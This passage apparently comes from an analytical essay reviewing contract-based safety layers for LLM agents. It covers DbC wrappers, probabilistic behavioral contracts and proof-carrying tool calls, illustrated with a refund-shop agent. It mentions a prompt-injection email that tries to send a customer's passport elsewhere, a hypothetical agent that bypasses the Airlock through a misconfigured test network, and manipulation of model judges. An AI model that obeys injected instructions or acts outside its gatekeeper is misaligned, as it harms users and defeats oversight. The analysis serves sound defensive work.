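*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) instead puts a contract around each call to the language model. ("DbC" is design by contract, the method that Jézéquel and Meyer thought would have saved Ariane 5.) The programmer writes preconditions for the model's input and postconditions for its output. If the output fails a check, the software sends the model the error message and asks it to try again, up to a set number of times.

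For a refund, the precondition might be that the input contains an authorized limit, and the postcondition that the proposed amount doesn't exceed it. The software can also have the model repair an input that fails its precondition, for instance by filling an empty field with a default value. But if the policy service returned no limit and the model supplied one, the input would pass, and the shop would lose the evidence that the service had failed.

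The software also returns an answer even if every attempt fails. The programmer chooses whether this is the unchecked output or a safe default. Leoveanu-Condrei describes this as degrading from verified to best-effort behaviour. Best-effort output may be acceptable for a product description, but for a refund the default should be to pay nothing.

The design guarantees a success rate, defined as the share of runs in which every check passes. The paper reports no measured rate. A programmer could write a postcondition about tone or bad advice, but if a language model judges it, the check is only as good as that model. Each contract covers one model call, so it can enforce "approval before refund" only if the programmer includes the earlier approval in the input.

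### A promise with a probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, writes contracts for a whole session and distinguishes hard rules, such as a spending limit, from soft rules, such as a professional tone. The contract has three numbers, p, δ and k:

- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step of the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the agent is breaking more than a share δ of the soft rules, it gets back within that tolerance in at most k steps.

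Suppose there are ten soft rules, δ is 0.1 and k is 3. If the agent breaks two soft rules at once, it has three steps to recover. But it may break one soft rule for the entire session, so an agent that was always rude could still satisfy the contract.

In theory, allowing recovery makes a large difference. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Recovery suits violations of tone, because an agent can apologize, but a shop can't count on getting back an excessive refund. In the experiments, the software prompted the model to correct soft violations but merely logged hard ones.

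The assumptions in this design are preconditions that must hold when the session starts. If the policy service breaks down midway through the session, the contract has no verdict like ContrAgent's "assumption failed", so the agent may be blamed.

Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers in 420 sessions of six turns each, half of them with a contract. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply satisfied 12 rules. On average, the agents satisfied 97.3% of the hard rules with a contract and 96.1% without. The difference was statistically significant for only two models. Since the software didn't correct hard violations, the improvement probably came mostly from putting the rules in the prompt.

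The judge found an average of 6.15 violations of the soft rules per session with a contract and 0.10 without. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise stay invisible. But Bhardwaj also reports that the same evaluator later checked the sessions without a contract and found almost no violations. Either the contract made the agents' behaviour worse by these rules, or the two sets of sessions didn't get the same check. The experiment therefore gives an integrator no reason to think the contract improved tone.

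It also had too few sessions to support a high p. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke no hard rule in its 30 sessions with a contract. Even if those sessions were independent, they would support a p of only about 0.90 with 95% confidence. Bhardwaj recommends at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, which would take about 300 sessions without a violation.

The work revealed that the contract relied on an unwritten assumption that the cloud platform's content filter would accept its wording. The default filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions because the contract's rules contained terms such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and reworded the rules. A shop that installed the original contract behind the stricter filter could have found its agent unusable, even though neither the filter nor the contract was faulty.

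Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities of the agents in a chain as if they failed independently. However, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that two copies of one model failed together in 90.0% of the tasks where either failed. They now limit each certified figure to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced it.

### A proof with every tool call

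*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove mathematically, before each tool call runs, that the call keeps the contract. A gatekeeper program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the Airlock can be much simpler than the agent.

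Suppose a refund must not cost the shop more than $42 in total, and the payment tool may add a fee of up to $1. The Airlock has a model of the tool, which describes everything the tool might do. To refund $42, the agent would have to prove that the total cost stays within $42 in every outcome the model allows. No such proof exists, because the fee could bring the cost to $43, but the agent can prove that a refund of $41 is safe. A rule that checked only the amount in the call would have allowed the $42 refund.

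The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcome in which the call broke the contract. A contract with an impossible assumption is likewise satisfied automatically, because there is no case in which it can be broken.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold from when it starts until it closes, whatever the agent does. In their example, an email contains an instruction for a travel agent to send a customer's passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock rejects the call because no proof can show that the address is approved, so it doesn't need to recognize the email as an attack.

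The theorem therefore requires no honesty or competence from the agent, but it does rest on seven assumptions about everything else. For the refund agent, they would look roughly like this:

| Assumption | Example | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It never accepts a false proof | Specialists, once for all users |
| The models cover what the tools can do | The fee is never more than $1 | The payment company |
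| The contract starts safely and stays safe between calls | Waiting for the agent's next call can't break the limit | Whoever writes the contract, by proof |
| The Airlock runs as designed | It runs the same call that it checked | The Airlock's provider |
| The records match the world | A refund recorded as costing $42 cost no more than that | The shop, from bank statements |
| The rules capture what the parties need | A limit on each refund is enough protection | The shop |
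| The agent can't act except through the Airlock | It has no password for the payment account | The Airlock's provider |

If the payment company actually charges $3, a refund of $41 costs $44, and the proof that allowed the refund is still valid. The proof about the wheel loader had the same weakness when a vehicle reported its speed in different units. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails.

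The theorem assumes that the agent is isolated, and somebody has to check that it is. Suppose a company tests an agent in what it believes is an isolated simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the test environment to the internet. The agent could then reach real outside systems without going through the Airlock, and the theorem's guarantee would no longer cover them. The company might catch the mistake by trying to open an outside web page from the test environment before the test.

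A computer has checked the proofs behind Proof-Carrying Contracts, but the paper contains no practical evaluation. It doesn't show how often an agent would find its proofs in time or how much useful work the agent would complete. This matters because an agent that never found a proof would be safe but would complete no useful work.

For judgements that no formula can express, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. A shop could have an expert rate the tone of each reply and let the agent send only replies that score at least 7 out of 10. The proof would establish only that the expert scored the reply at least 7, and the customer might still find it rude. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that people can manipulate an expert through the evidence it receives, for instance by writing a hotel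 description to win a good rating. They recommend testing experts on borderline and adversarial examples before relying on them.
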